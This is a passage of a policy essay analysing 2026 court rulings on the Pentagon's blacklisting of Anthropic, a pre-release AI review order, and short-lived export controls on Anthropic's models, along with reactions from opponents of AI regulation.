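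Lin's final ruling came on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and violated the 2010 law. Her main evidence was:

- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it, and the government had backed away from its claim that the company could.
- The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.
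- On March 4, the day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here".
- Officials went on to discuss sensitive work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. By then the Pentagon's lawyers had also retreated from Hegseth's ban on contractors. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

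The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to pause the other designation, citing an active military conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had a good answer to the point that Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivery. The company trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot stay on an old one forever, so Anthropic could build its limits into the next Claude without a back door. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the prospect of a model shutting down unexpectedly during a military operation. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, and Lin had noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before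 the military uses it.

The courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different laws. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that this required no bad motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, which is narrower.

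Lin and the appeals court majority also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, which the different wording of the laws can't explain. Lin thought he was punishing a critic. The majority thought he had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. The majority's account fits the Pentagon's decision to drop Claude, but it fits the wider bans less well, since they covered agencies and companies that had no part in the contract. However, the appeals court was not reviewing those bans.

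Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling turned a protection against foreign spies into a way to coerce American suppliers.

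On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label remains in place, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

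### The order on pre-release review

The June 2 order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", had a narrower purpose. Models had become good at finding flaws in software, and early access to a model would let the government and certain "trusted partners" find and repair flaws before criminals could use it too. The plan is sensible, and it works only if they act quickly.

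Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed asks developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

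The order gives officials less formal power than Biden's did, because Biden's made reporting compulsory, but a company may still find it hard to refuse to take part. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expects that participation may become an industry norm. Developers also have to consider what else the government can do to them, and the Commerce Department gave an example ten days after the order.

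The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Officials have reason to keep the test questions in the unpublished framework secret, since developers could train their models to pass and enemies could learn which abilities worry the government most. This doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because a company can know which models are covered, who decides and how long a review may take without learning anything about the tests.

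### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models in response. A developer can't easily tell which users are American, so an order restricting foreigners' access can end access for everyone.

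Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a letter Reuters obtained (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). The fear was reasonable given Mythos's hacking abilities, and the United States has restricted exports of much less dangerous software.

Export controls normally cover the transfer of a technology, but Lutnick applied them to people who merely used a model on Anthropic's computers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of the law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order. The export control statute exempts decisions like this one from the usual court review of agency actions.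 Anthropic could have raised constitutional objections, but it had no ordinary way to ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough.

The department authorized release to some trusted partners and then withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The order had lasted 18 days.

Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute, according to the EIN Presswire release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company's draft bill that autumn would have moved the decision to a judge.

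### How opponents of safety rules reacted

The Cato Institute was consistent. In 2024 one of its analysts attacked the Center for AI Policy's permit bill as requiring government permission for speech. Cato later joined the civil liberties groups FIRE and EFF, among others, in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic against the Pentagon.

Dean Ball, the critic of the restrictions on new models, was too. Within nine days of the designation, he had joined a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court, alongside the Foundation for American Innovation and other groups that favor technological progress.

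Sacks's position is less clear. If the reports of his calls are right, he helped weaken the review order, which fits his earlier opposition to AI rules. But in March, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court, he had used Andreessen's story about Biden officials to attack Anthropic. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz do not seem to have objected publicly to the restrictions on new models.

Much of the industry supported Anthropic. Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. Thayer's brief is the only outside one supporting the government on the appeals court's docket.

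Opponents of state power over AI therefore split once a Republican administration used it. Ball and Cato objected to the power itself, while others seem to have objected mainly to the officials who held it in 2024, or have not given their reasons.

### Three explanations

The events of 2026 have at least three possible explanations, each supporting a different argument from 2024. State power over AI may be dangerous whoever holds it, as accelerationists warned. The risks may have become real enough to force any government to act, as safety advocates predicted. Or officials may have acted arbitrarily because Congress had never written clear rules for them. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

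| Evidence | If state power is the danger | If the risks forced action | If unclear law is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials treat equally capable models | Political allies get easier terms | All companies get similar terms | Terms differ for no apparent reason |
| Why a restriction ends | The company makes a political or business concession | The company fixes the problem, or tests show less danger | The two sides bargain, because no rule says what is enough |
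| What governments with no grudge against the company do | Very little | Much the same | Whatever their own laws make easy |
| What happens after Congress passes a clear law | Officials find a way around it | Restrictions continue, with evidence behind them | Decisions become predictable |

The designation of Anthropic is the best evidence that state power is the danger. The dispute was over a contract, not anything Claude had done, and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics as they punished it. A new fear of AI does not explain the designation, because in January the Pentagon's strategy had ranked the risk of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment", as *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes it.

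But this evidence supports the accelerationists' case against safety laws less than it seems to, because Hegseth and Lutnick used procurement and export laws that were already in force in 2024. The veto of SB 1047 did not limit those powers, and the bill would not have expanded them.

The June measures fit better with the view that the risks forced the government to act. They followed a real jump in the models' hacking ability and came from an administration that had spent more than a year dismissing such dangers. Officials also restricted OpenAI, whose president had helped launch a political group against heavy AI regulation, so a grudge against Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. It is unclear why the Commerce Department changed its mind after 18 days. If Anthropic had added a safeguard or the tests had turned out better than expected, that would support the government's account.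 If the company had conceded something unrelated to the models' abilities, the order would look more like leverage.

Hegseth acted against the same company on the same day under two laws, so the two court rulings are a rare test of how much clear law matters. The narrowly worded law did not stop him from acting, and the Pentagon conceded that it had broken some of the required procedures. That law did give a judge firm grounds to set his decision aside, but only after almost six months, and he won under the broader law. The wording may not have decided the outcomes, because this is one case before different judges, who also disagreed about his motives. Still, the rulings suggest that a precise statute restrains officials mostly afterwards, in court, and that a company needs enough money to last until then.
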